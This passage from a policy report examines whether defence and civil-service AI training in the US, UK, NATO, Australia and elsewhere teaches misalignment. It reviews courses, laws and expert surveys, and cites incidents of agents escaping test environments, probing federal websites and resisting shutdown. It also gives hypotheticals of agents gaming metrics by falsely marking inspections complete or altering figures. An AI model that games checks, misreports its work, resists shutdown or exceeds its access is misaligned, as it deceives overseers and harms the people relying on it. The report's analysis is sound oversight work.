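Congress addressed AI training again in section 1515 of the defence authorization act for 2026, which requires the department to add AI to its personnel's annual cybersecurity training. This training will reach far more people than any elective, and personnel will have to repeat it, unlike the Marines' course.

Treating AI as a cybersecurity subject favours the risks of attack and misuse. Security courses teach people to protect passwords, recognize fraudulent emails and keep secrets off public systems, so the obvious topics to add are prompt injection and careless use of chatbots. A course designer could comply fully with the act without considering what an AI system might do when nobody has attacked it.

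Misalignment would fit into existing security training. The department's annual course already warns about insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who harm their own organization. Anthropic's blackmail study applies the term to AI models in its subtitle, *How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. An AI agent with access to email and files is in much the same position as a trusted clerk. The standard precautions against a dishonest clerk also work fairly well against an agent: limiting its access to what it needs, keeping records it can't alter, and having someone else check its work.

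The comparison between AI agents and human insiders has limits. Investigators look for debt, resentment or foreign contacts in a human insider, and an agent has none of these. Thousands of copies of one model may also share the same flaw, whereas human traitors are usually few. Still, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems caused a cybersecurity incident without any human attacker directing them, so a course meant to teach security would be incomplete if it left out such cases.

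### Faults and off switches

US defense policy on AI comes closer to addressing misalignment than the course descriptions do. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. It expects personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and wants to minimize unintended bias. Under the fifth principle, "governable", the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and its systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

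"Unintended behavior" covers both the pursuit of an unintended goal and a frozen screen, so the principle falls somewhere between "absent" and "named" on the three-level scale. Its vagueness is partly a strength, because people can switch off a dangerous system without first working out why it is dangerous.

Switching a system off helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The platoon would soon notice that its supply truck had not arrived. But an agent that manages maintenance for 100 vehicles might be instructed to keep reported readiness at 95% or more. If only 80 vehicles were fit for use, it could meet that target by marking 15 overdue inspections as complete. The commander would see 95 vehicles listed as ready and have no reason to switch the agent off. By gaming its specification in this way, the agent could hide the problem until the unit needed the vehicles.

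People must also be able to switch the system off. In the shutdown experiments, clear instructions were usually enough to get models to allow this, but one model often resisted anyway. Engineers can avoid depending on a model's cooperation by giving people a switch that the model can't reach, such as a separate circuit that cuts the power. This is easier with a truck than with software that runs on many computers.

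#### Weapons that act by themselves

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement. The first version, issued in 2012 and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects that human operators "did not intend to be the targets".

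This definition depends on the result, not the cause, so it would cover a weapon that hit the wrong target because it had learned the wrong goal. But the 2012 directive's list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming and decoys, and most of these are misuse, attack or ordinary malfunction. The closest it comes to goal misgeneralization is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which describes when a learned goal might go wrong but not how.

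The directive's remedies are better than its list of causes. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, which could expose a wrong goal if the tests vary the right things. A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or stop or ask the operator for more input. These limits reduce the damage whatever goal the weapon is pursuing. The directive also requires training for operators on what a system's autonomy can and can't do, and an instructor who wanted to explain goal misgeneralization could cite that requirement.

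However, it does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as supply trucks, or to cyber capabilities, such as agents that hack. A planning agent also does not count as a weapon just because officers rely on its advice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, as a weapon system. That would require changing training as well as definitions.

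On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, CSIS reports. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security warned that people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems" and "agentic warfare". Clearer terms would help instructors too, but defining a weapon by how much a human supervises it will not by itself explain why it might pursue the wrong thing.

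### Who has to think about advanced AI?

Congress has given the more speculative questions to senior officials. Section 1535 of the 2026 act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, analyse its risks and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

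Lawfare describes the committee's job as planning for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence, a term the act does not define. The committee could therefore focus on systems that might exist in ten years or start with the agents that staff officers are building now. Its duty to analyse risk is broad enough to cover both misalignment and threats from foreign AI, but defence officials may see the foreign threats as more urgent.

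Two neighbouring sections of the Act have more immediate uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1533 creates a team to set standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. Section 1534 creates a task force to develop sandboxes, isolated computing environments for experiments and training. The task force will have to consider misaligned agents at some point, because agents at Anthropic and OpenAI have got out of test environments.

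The Department of Defense also has specialists whose work should include misalignment. Its job description for an *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* requires the specialist to record failure modes, assess technical and mission risks, and know the theory of machine learning. Someone with those qualifications could explain to a class why a correctly rewarded system may still learn the wrong goal.

This arrangement resembles the 2020 strategy, in which different types of learner needed different knowledge. It has worked well enough for other dangerous equipment. Soldiers can handle ammunition safely without studying chemistry, but they do learn what dangerous ammunition looks like and whom to tell. The equivalent for AI would be a few signs of misalignment and a contact for reporting them, which would fit into a 45-minute course.

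### Britain, NATO and Australia

British policy is somewhat more explicit about systems that change or move to new settings. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence set out five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires the ministry to keep testing systems, particularly as they learn or when it uses them in new contexts. Such testing is good protection against goal misgeneralization, but the ministry presents it as a matter of performance and does not describe a system that performs well at the wrong task.

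The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns these principles into duties for the people who develop, buy and use AI. It requires defence organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so someone has to ask what has changed since the last test. But a requirement to assess risks does not show that ordinary soldiers have learned about them.

British military ethics teaching also relies on discussion. The Centre for Military Ethics at King's College London produces packs of playing cards with a question on each card for soldiers to argue about in spare moments. The cards cost little and can reach people who will never take an elective. A question about autonomous weapons could lead to a good conversation about machines that learn the wrong goal, but only if someone in the group already knows that this can happen.

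NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI include "governability", in almost the same words as the American version. Members should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The agreement spreads the idea of an off switch to countries with much smaller AI programmes. Officers there, like their American counterparts, learn what to do about unintended behaviour but not what causes it.

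Australia has a more practical document. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the defence department's research arm, organizes the subject around five questions: who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, how they can trust it, how to use it lawfully, and how to record its actions. It also provides a checklist and a risk matrix for project teams.

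The question about records would have helped the commander with the 100 vehicles if a log had shown that one agent marked 15 inspections complete in the same minute and that no mechanic had been near the vehicles.

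## What are civil servants taught about AI risk?

Civil service courses mostly teach staff to protect information, check AI output and take responsibility for the result. Courses whose contents are public either leave out misalignment or mention it without explaining it. Some newer courses on AI agents teach safeguards that would also limit a misaligned agent, and some official guidance describes agents that behave in ways nobody intended. But this guidance is mainly for people who build, buy or secure AI systems, and many civil servants may never take more than a short introductory course.

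### One compulsory course from beginning to end

The introductory course at the U.S. Department of Commerce is unusually good evidence because its full text is public, including the quizzes and answers. The version of 1 April 2026 is 12 pages long and begins with a glossary. The glossary describes a language model as a very powerful autocomplete, and machine learning as a method by which computers find patterns in thousands of examples instead of following rules that people wrote.

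That partly explains goal misgeneralization, since a computer that finds its own patterns may find one that nobody intended. The course doesn't complete the explanation, and instead teaches that AI goes wrong because it learns from human data and so picks up human mistakes and prejudices. This is true, but the levels in the coin experiment contained neither, and the agent still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always in the same place during training.

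The course then introduces AI agents as "like digital employees" that can work for several minutes without guidance. On the next page it calls AI a tool and adds that "the person using it is responsible for its outcomes". Both comparisons make the user answerable, but they suggest different precautions. A manager knows that a new employee may misunderstand an instruction, cut corners or hide a mistake, and nobody worries about a hammer in that way. The course asks staff to act as the AI's "supervisor", but nearly all its advice on supervising concerns the finished work. (Whether users' responsibility is a good reason to call AI a tool is a separate question.)

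The course also warns that a system can import society's prejudices and that relying on its output in decisions about people could lead to illegal discrimination, so it does not present AI as neutral in every sense. It teaches staff a version of the values criticism and gives one sentence to the goals criticism.

That sentence comes under "Reputational Risks", straight after a warning about invented facts. It reports that some very smart models might "scheme", meaning they "pretend to follow rules while secretly trying to bypass them" for a better score. The course hasn't mentioned that developers score models during training, so a reader may not know what score this is. The course names misalignment without explaining it, though one more sentence would have been enough to say that developers reward a model for scoring well and that it may learn to get the score without doing the job. The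 heading is also unfortunate, since it suggests that the main danger of a deceptive agent is reputational damage.

The course was evidently written with some awareness of the research, since two of the 14 items on its reading list concern deception by models. One is OpenAI's study of scheming, and the description of that study contains the document's only use of the word "misalignment".

### A good rule with the wrong reason

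The course's most useful advice for anyone working with agents is the principle of "Least Agency", which is that staff should give an AI tool only the data and permissions it needs for the job. This would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but the course presents it as a way to protect privacy. The reason given in the quiz is that it reduces how much sensitive information a system can remember or store.

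The reason for the rule matters because it determines when people will think the rule applies. Suppose an employee wants an agent to tidy up her department's published web pages of trade statistics. None of the data is private, so if she thinks of Least Agency as a privacy rule, she may see no harm in letting the agent edit the whole site. But if the agent is told to make the pages pass an automatic consistency check, it might change the figures until they agree. If she had learned the rule as a limit on what an agent can *do*, she would give it a copy of the pages, compare the edited copy with the original, and publish the corrections herself.

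The rule about human review has a similar weakness. Staff must review and approve everything AI produces before anyone shares it or uses it for a decision. This works well for a draft letter, but an agent may open files, send messages or delete records before it produces anything to review. The course has no advice on checking those actions.

Staff must also report "misuse, security issues, or questionable outputs". If an agent produced a good table but tried to open a colleague's mailbox in the process, an alert employee might report the attempt as a security issue, but one who looked only at the table would find nothing questionable.

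### What the quizzes reward

The course contains ten multiple-choice questions. Two are about what generative AI is and how "reasoning" models work. The other eight are about harm, and the table sorts them by the source of the harm.

| Origin of harm | What the course covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Pasting secrets into public chatbots, sharing too much data, making deepfakes | 4 |
| Attack | Hackers who steal data or trick an AI system into passing a dangerous file | 2 |
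| Output error | Invented facts, bias, accidental copying of protected work | 2 |
| Misalignment | One sentence on scheming and two items on the reading list | 0 |

Two of the four questions on misuse are about Least Agency, so staff will probably remember both the rule and its explanation.

Two of the wrong answers describe AI trying to take control or ignoring people. One question asks why the complexity of AI systems puts the agency's network at risk, and the correct answer is that hackers could exploit hidden flaws. The wrong answers are that AI will cause a power cut, that it will stop employees from using the internet, and that "The AI will try to take over the company's website." Another question asks which breakthrough took AI beyond simple chatting, and one wrong answer is "The ability to ignore human commands".

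Both are wrong answers to the questions asked, and a quiz needs some wrong answers. But an employee could easily conclude that the idea of an AI system acting against people's wishes is a joke.

Less than six months later, Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several federal sites in unexpected ways. The agents had reached public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and from the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also made a simple, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also reported rogue activity aimed at other agencies, including the Commerce Department itself, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

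Nobody reported that an agent had taken over a website, and OpenAI found no sign that its agents had obtained nonpublic SEC data. The agents also came from outside, so even an employee who followed every rule in the course could not have prevented their visits. Such a visit would look like an attack to the department's security staff, even if nobody had intended one. Staff who know this can happen will at least not assume that a human hacker is behind every strange request.

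The course is on version 3.0, so the department evidently revises it. The department could replace the question about taking over a website with one about these incidents without making the course longer.

### What federal law requires

The main U.S. federal law on AI training for civilian staff is the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act. It covers people who manage programmes, buy goods and services, develop or test systems, run logistics or estimate costs, and anyone else an agency head adds. The Defense Department and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons are exempt. The act does not govern every federal course. The Commerce Department bases its own requirement on an executive order, a White House budget office memorandum and directives from the government's personnel office, OPM, and does not cite the act.

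Under the act, the training programme must include information on six topics:

- the science underlying AI, including how it works
- the technological features of AI systems, at an introductory level
- how AI can benefit the federal government
- the risks of AI, "including discrimination and risks to privacy"
- ways to reduce those risks, including efforts to create and identify "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" AI
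- future trends, including trends for national security

Misalignment is not one of the two risks the act names. The word "including" leaves room for others, so a course designer could cover goal misgeneralization under risks, safe AI, or how AI works, but could also leave it out entirely and still comply with the act.

The act requires the budget office to revise the programme at least once every two years to include new information about AI, and this rule is the best reason in the act for adding misalignment. President Biden signed the act in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The blackmail experiments and the agents that broke into outside systems would count as new information on any reasonable interpretation.

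The act also covers the right people. A contracting officer can ask for things that an ordinary user can't, such as a record of every action an agent takes, or evidence that the supplier tested it in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Officers are unlikely to ask for such tests unless they know why a system that does well in ordinary tests might still fail.

But the act requires little evidence that participants learn the material. The budget office has to measure participation and collect feedback, but participants can give good feedback without having understood what they were taught. The act expires in October 2032.

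OPM also offers training for federal employees in general. OPM (2024) described an earlier series, "Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals", as a way to give them a foundational understanding. Its current package, *2026 AI Training*, is ten files for agencies to load into their own learning systems, with a focus on "responsible and effective use in government settings". OPM lists no topics on the download page, so the page isn't enough to rate the training. These copies are date-stamped August 2025, so they predate all the incidents of 2026.

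### Courses about agents

Civil servants can take optional courses on agents. Graduate School USA, which trains government employees, offers several, and their outlines cover risk more extensively than those of courses that aren't about agents.

The first module of Graduate School USA's *AI Fundamentals for Government Employees Course* explains machine learning, and in the second, students ask ChatGPT a question. The third covers privacy, copyright, liability, bias, transparency and accountability, and includes an exercise on how to stop a chatbot from training on one's data. The course outline does not mention agents, but a second four-hour course does, and the school's *AI Fundamentals for Government Employees Bootcamp* combines the two. Students learn to check output against a list, recognize automation bias, and use agents "with appropriate human oversight". The only danger of agents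 listed in the outline is an attack, prompt injection.

Students on Graduate School USA's more specialized *AI Agents for Government Workflows Course* learn about an agent's planning loop, the tools it can use and its "containment boundary", the limits it is supposed to stay within. They compare arrangements in which a person approves each step, watches the agent and can intervene, or keeps overall command. They also practise "red teaming", looking for ways an agent could go wrong before it does.

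Graduate School USA lists "data drift, concept drift, and objective drift" among the same course's topics, along with how to detect each. Data drift usually means that a system's inputs have changed, and concept drift means that the right answer for a given input has changed. "Objective drift" presumably means that an agent has moved away from its assigned task, which makes it the closest topic to misalignment in any of these outlines.

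In goal misgeneralization, however, the system has the wrong goal from the beginning, and a change in circumstances reveals it. The word "drift" doesn't fit, because it suggests that the system started with the right goal. Suppose an agency trains an AI system to put urgent benefit claims first, and all the urgent claims in its training cases came by telephone. The system may learn to put telephone claims first. If people later start submitting urgent claims online, an official who compares the system's decisions with last year's will find that it still treats telephone claims the same way. The official won't see any drift in its objective, because the objective hasn't changed. Monitoring for data drift would work better, since it could show that claims had begun to arrive by a new route.

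One outline of the agents course lists early signs that an agentic tool "may be failing". The other, Graduate School USA's *AI Agents for Government Workflows Course Syllabus*, lists early warning signs of "agent misuse". This small difference matters because an official who suspects a failing agent will look at what the agent did, whereas one who suspects misuse will look at what the user asked for and may stop there if the request was reasonable.

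Other courses teach useful controls without naming misalignment. In *Human–AI Integration in Government Workflows*, a course from SDFM, a professional society for defence finance staff, students evaluate a proposed agent by its goal, trigger, inputs, actions, boundaries and oversight. They consider whether it should have access to one folder or the whole organization. The course presents limiting permissions as part of deciding what an agent may do, a reason the Commerce course omits. The outline also warns against "rubber-stamping", or approving an agent's work without really checking it.

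Officials can also learn to build agents. Students on Graduate School USA's *AI Agent Development for Government Workflows (Intermediate) (Self-Paced)* study logging, limits on autonomy, "failure modes to watch" and how to test an agent's behaviour, then build a working agent. An instructor could easily use specification gaming as an example of a failure mode, but the outline doesn't show whether any does.

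The most accessible advanced course is probably a free one from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. It began on 14 July 2026 and consisted of nine weekly one-hour sessions, open to federal and state employees, members of the military and some partners. GSA expected participants to already understand prompting, context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and how models generate answers, so someone who had just finished the Commerce course would not qualify.

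The compulsory course introduces everyone to agents, while the optional courses cover how to control them. The Commerce course describes agents as something that can "do a job for you", which suggests that they aren't just for specialists, so it doesn't seem sensible to make the training on controlling them optional.

### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Public descriptions of British courses emphasise opportunity much more than risk. One Big Thing is an annual training drive for the whole civil service. The introduction to the 2025 campaign takes 15 minutes and, according to Civil Service Learning's *AI for All* (2026), starts with a video in which the minister Darren Jones encourages civil servants to embrace AI. Participants then see a timeline of AI in government and a case study of how curiosity and leadership helped staff at the Met Office, the national weather service, to cope with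 change. The description also mentions a cheat sheet for writing prompts. By the end, participants should be aware of the "opportunities and challenges" that AI brings, but the description doesn't name any of the challenges.

A 15-minute introductory course can't cover much, and it has good reason to reassure people who find AI intimidating, but more advanced courses could cover what it omits. The GOV.UK collection *Artificial intelligence skills for all* arranges courses by level, and any of its practitioner courses on machine learning, deep learning and large language models could explain goal misgeneralization. But no title in the collection mentions safety, risk or ethics. The word "agent" appears only in the phrase "an agent for change", which describes AI in a course for senior officials.

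A new curriculum for digital skills, data and AI appeared in April 2026, and the National School of Government and Public Services opened in October, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development*. The school is for every civil servant and includes practical training in AI. The curriculum directs people to courses on the existing learning platform and describes each one more clearly, so it may have changed how civil servants find courses more than what they learn. This year's One Big Thing is themed "AI in Action". If it leads more staff to try AI agents, advice on supervising them would be timely.

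Australia publishes more, including the full text of the Digital Transformation Agency's staff module, though the module's checklist leaves out misalignment. The agency also supplies *AI in government fundamentals*, a free course that the country's public service academy, the APS Academy, offers to all staff. The course promises to make them informed about the applications and risks of AI, confident about when to use generative AI, and "empowered to apply your own judgement".

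These courses are not entirely independent of one another. The Commerce course lists Australian staff guidance on public generative AI among its references. Two governments may therefore leave out the same subject because one borrowed from the other, not because experts in each separately decided that staff did not need it.

New Zealand's public servants have access to self-paced training on four topics: an introduction to AI, safe and responsible use, practical skills, and the present and future of AI. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *New training supports safe and practical use of AI* emphasizes "human judgement, responsibility and oversight". The first topic covers how AI differs from traditional digital tools. It would be a good place to explain that people write the rules of a spreadsheet but not the goals that a trained system learns. The course description isn't detailed enough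 to tell whether the lesson does this.

Canada's main public text for staff is the federal government's guide to generative AI, rather than a course. The guide's principles form the acronym FASTER (fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant). Like the Australian checklist, they mostly describe how a conscientious person should use AI.

The table rates the courses on the three-level scale. "Absent" means absent from the public evidence. That evidence is strong for the Australian module but weak for a course known only from a short description.

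| Course | Public evidence | Harms mentioned | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Full text | All four origins | Named |
| OPM *2026 AI Training* | Download page | None listed | Unclear |
| Graduate School USA, first fundamentals course | Outline | Misuse and output error | Absent |
| Graduate School USA, second fundamentals course | Outline | Attack and output error | Absent |
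| Graduate School USA, agents course | Outline | Attack and several kinds of drift | Named, if "objective drift" counts |
| SDFM course on agents | Outline | Attack and over-reliance | Absent |
| UK *AI for All* introduction | Description | Unspecified "challenges" | Absent |
| Australian staff module | Full text | Misuse and output error | Absent |
| New Zealand AI Development Series | Description | Output error | Absent |

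None of the courses reaches the level of "explained". An instructor on the agents course might well get there in class.

### Guidance that goes further

Some government guidance covers what the courses leave out. In 2019, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, a guide for the public sector. The guide lists "misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour" as a safety risk, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a harmful way to pursue its objective that its designers hadn't anticipated. This describes specification gaming, and it was available to British departments six years before the One Big Thing course on AI.

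Singapore issued a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's powers before deployment, making named people accountable for it, adding technical controls and preparing the people who will use it. The risks it considers include an agent acting outside its authority. Its controls would work whether the cause was an attacker, a badly written instruction or a misgeneralized goal.

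Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and allied countries published joint guidance on agents in 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It treats an agent's behaviour as a separate category of risk, alongside excessive permissions and poor configuration, because an agent may pursue a goal in ways that its designers did not intend. The guidance therefore offers a better justification for Least Agency than the Commerce course does, since one reason to restrict an agent's permissions is that the agent itself might misuse them.

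M-25-21, the budget office memorandum that the Commerce Department cites, is also stricter than the course. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and provide a fail-safe. High-impact systems are those whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, which probably excludes an agent that tidies web pages.

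All this guidance addresses organizations and technical teams, but it may also protect ordinary staff who never read it. If the security team has limited an agent to one folder, the employee who uses it doesn't need to know why. But central controls will not catch everything, and an employee who works with an agent every day is well placed to notice when it does something odd. Like soldiers, civil servants would mainly need to know a few signs of misalignment and whom to tell.

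### What 250,000 trainees can show

The largest body of evidence on civil service AI training comes from InnovateUS, a nonprofit that offers free courses and has trained more than 250,000 public employees in AI, design and data analysis. Its main course on responsible AI has two parts, the second titled "Understanding Risks and Building Resilience", according to its *At-your-own pace online courses*. In October 2026, InnovateUS published a report based on surveys of participants before and after their courses.

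*51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the main results from 106,300 responses before training and 67,002 after it, collected between June 2024 and May 2026. Just over half of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14% had tried it only in private. Of those who didn't use it, 28% thought it did not apply to their job, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to.

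These numbers help explain the content of introductory courses. Someone who has never used a chatbot and doesn't know whether the rules allow it needs help with both before a lesson on goal misgeneralization will mean much. But the figures cover two years in which AI use grew rapidly, so the share of complete beginners is probably lower now than the average suggests.

After training, participants reported more confidence and could better imagine practical uses for AI. New York State had a similar result when it tried InnovateUS courses alongside an assistant based on Google's Gemini. According to Government Technology, 87% of participants had no previous AI training, and overall confidence rose by 36%.

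The surveys measured confidence and intentions, not whether people kept using AI, whether public services improved, or whether participants could recognize a bad answer. Blake notes that the report acknowledges the first two limits and that the sample was voluntary. The second survey also had only 63% as many responses as the first. If the people who dropped out were initially less confident, average confidence would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

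For example, suppose that 60% of those who answered both surveys felt confident from the start, compared with 30% of those who answered only the first. About 49% of respondents would be confident in the first survey and 60% in the second, an increase of 11 percentage points, even though no one's confidence had changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only people who answered both surveys.

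Confidence is also an ambiguous result where risk is concerned, since an official who gains it may approve an agent's work too readily.

Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, who introduced the report, acknowledge in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* that much remains unknown, including whether training changes how a caseworker or budget analyst does the job and whether residents are better off. They also describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for a children's court. The worker pasted in confidential family details and did not notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. A good introductory course might have prevented both the misuse and the output error, which is a strong argument for teaching the basics first.

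Their discussion of wider risks is less convincing. They begin with "P(doom)", the estimated probability that advanced AI will kill everyone, and suggest that it is more reasonable to see AI as "normal technology". They think people spend so much energy debating a possible catastrophe that they overlook practical uses. But this leaves out the risks that fall between extinction and those of ordinary office software. Less than four weeks before they published, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had been using government websites in unexpected ways. Officials need to know how to respond to such behaviour even if they think P(doom) is negligible.

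InnovateUS already surveys tens of thousands of public employees, so it could easily add a question to test whether they would notice such behaviour. The question could present a summary in which an agent reports that a task went well, along with a short activity log showing that the agent changed a file it had no reason to touch, and ask whether they would approve the work. Asking this before and after a course would measure whether employees got better at noticing the problem, which their reported confidence can't show.

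## Does the tool framing change how people judge and use AI?

In experiments, describing an AI system as a tool or as an agent can change whom people hold responsible for what it does. There is much less evidence on whether the description changes how carefully people supervise AI, and no study seems to have tested this in a professional course. AI experts who expect future systems to be tools tend to worry less about catastrophic risk, but that correlation doesn't show that this expectation made them less worried.

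### Two sets of beliefs among experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About one in ten answered, giving a sample of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 37% agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", which states the neutral tool framing as a prediction.

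| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
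| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The other four statements were more general. For example, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about, and 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time.

The averages come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. With such small groups, the gap between 2.57 and 3.50 on the first statement could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap between safety researchers and academics on switching AIs off. The safety researchers only mildly doubted that future AIs will be tools, but they firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn them off.

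Field found that the beliefs formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that we can turn off a misbehaving AI, and that development should go faster. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to worry about catastrophe.

These are clusters of beliefs rather than of people, and many respondents must have held beliefs from both. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

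### How many experts know about instrumental convergence?

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Suppose one agent has to translate a library and another has to design a bridge. Neither can finish if someone switches it off, and both would finish sooner with more computing power. Each therefore has a reason to keep running and acquire resources, even though nobody gave it those goals.

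An agent with a reason to resist shutdown may still not resist. It might not plan far enough ahead to see that being switched off matters, or a strong enough goal of obeying people might outweigh the reason. But such a reason could lead a system with a harmless assignment to resist control, even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

The survey's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who chose "know a fair amount" or "know it well" on a five-point scale. Another 16% knew a little, and a table in the paper puts the other 63% in the category "never heard/only heard". At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, so the abstract is wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing else.

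Among the experts, 47% knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, and 23% knew scalable oversight that well. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems more capable than people. But 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so not knowing a safety term may partly reflect how specialized AI researchers are.

### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

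Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% expected future AIs to be tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, adding the missing ideas to a course might change students' minds.

The influence could also run the other way, because someone who already thinks the risks are overstated has little reason to read about them. A person's job might also explain both what they have read and what they believe. About 23 of the 111 respondents knew the term at least fairly well. If seven of them were safety researchers, none of whom expected AIs to be tools, and the other 16 agreed at the same rate as respondents who knew the term less well (41%), about 29% of the 23 would agree. That would match the survey result, even though knowing the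 term had made no difference to anyone outside safety research.

People can also hold the belief without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Although 63% knew almost nothing about it, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation.

Some well-informed people also remain unconvinced. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what, and rarely over present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that countermeasures will keep pace with dangerous AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control is impossible. Podcast guests aren't typical experts, but disagreement between people who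 both know the vocabulary suggests that unfamiliarity explains at most part of why some remain unconvinced.

One part of Field's survey could test cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read, then had them rate the nine statements again. Three passages warned about powerful technology: one by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, did not mention existential risk and served as a baseline.

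Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to show that any of the passages had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested short extracts, which are a poor substitute for a course.

### Who gets the blame

Better evidence on the framing comes from experiments that describe the same events in different ways. In Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, roughly 320 people read about a picture made with AI. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right.

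Readers of the "agent" version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist who used the AI. This complicates Garvey's worry that talk of AI "going rogue" draws attention away from the companies that built it. In this experiment, the tool description favoured the developer by putting more of the responsibility on the user.

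A later experiment found much weaker effects. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error". The other described the same events in language suited to an instrument. Students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 out of 100 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version.

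The researchers found an effect only when they took students' experience with AI into account. Students with little experience held the chatbot more responsible in the agent version, but those with more experience did not. In the statistical model, agent language also reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, although the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version (72 compared with 69). The evidence is thin, but it suggests that wording may matter most to beginners, who are the main audience for introductory courses.

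#### When the AI chooses the method

An AI system's actions may matter more than the label people give it. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts. In the first, the user ordered the hacking. In the second, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to get it. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

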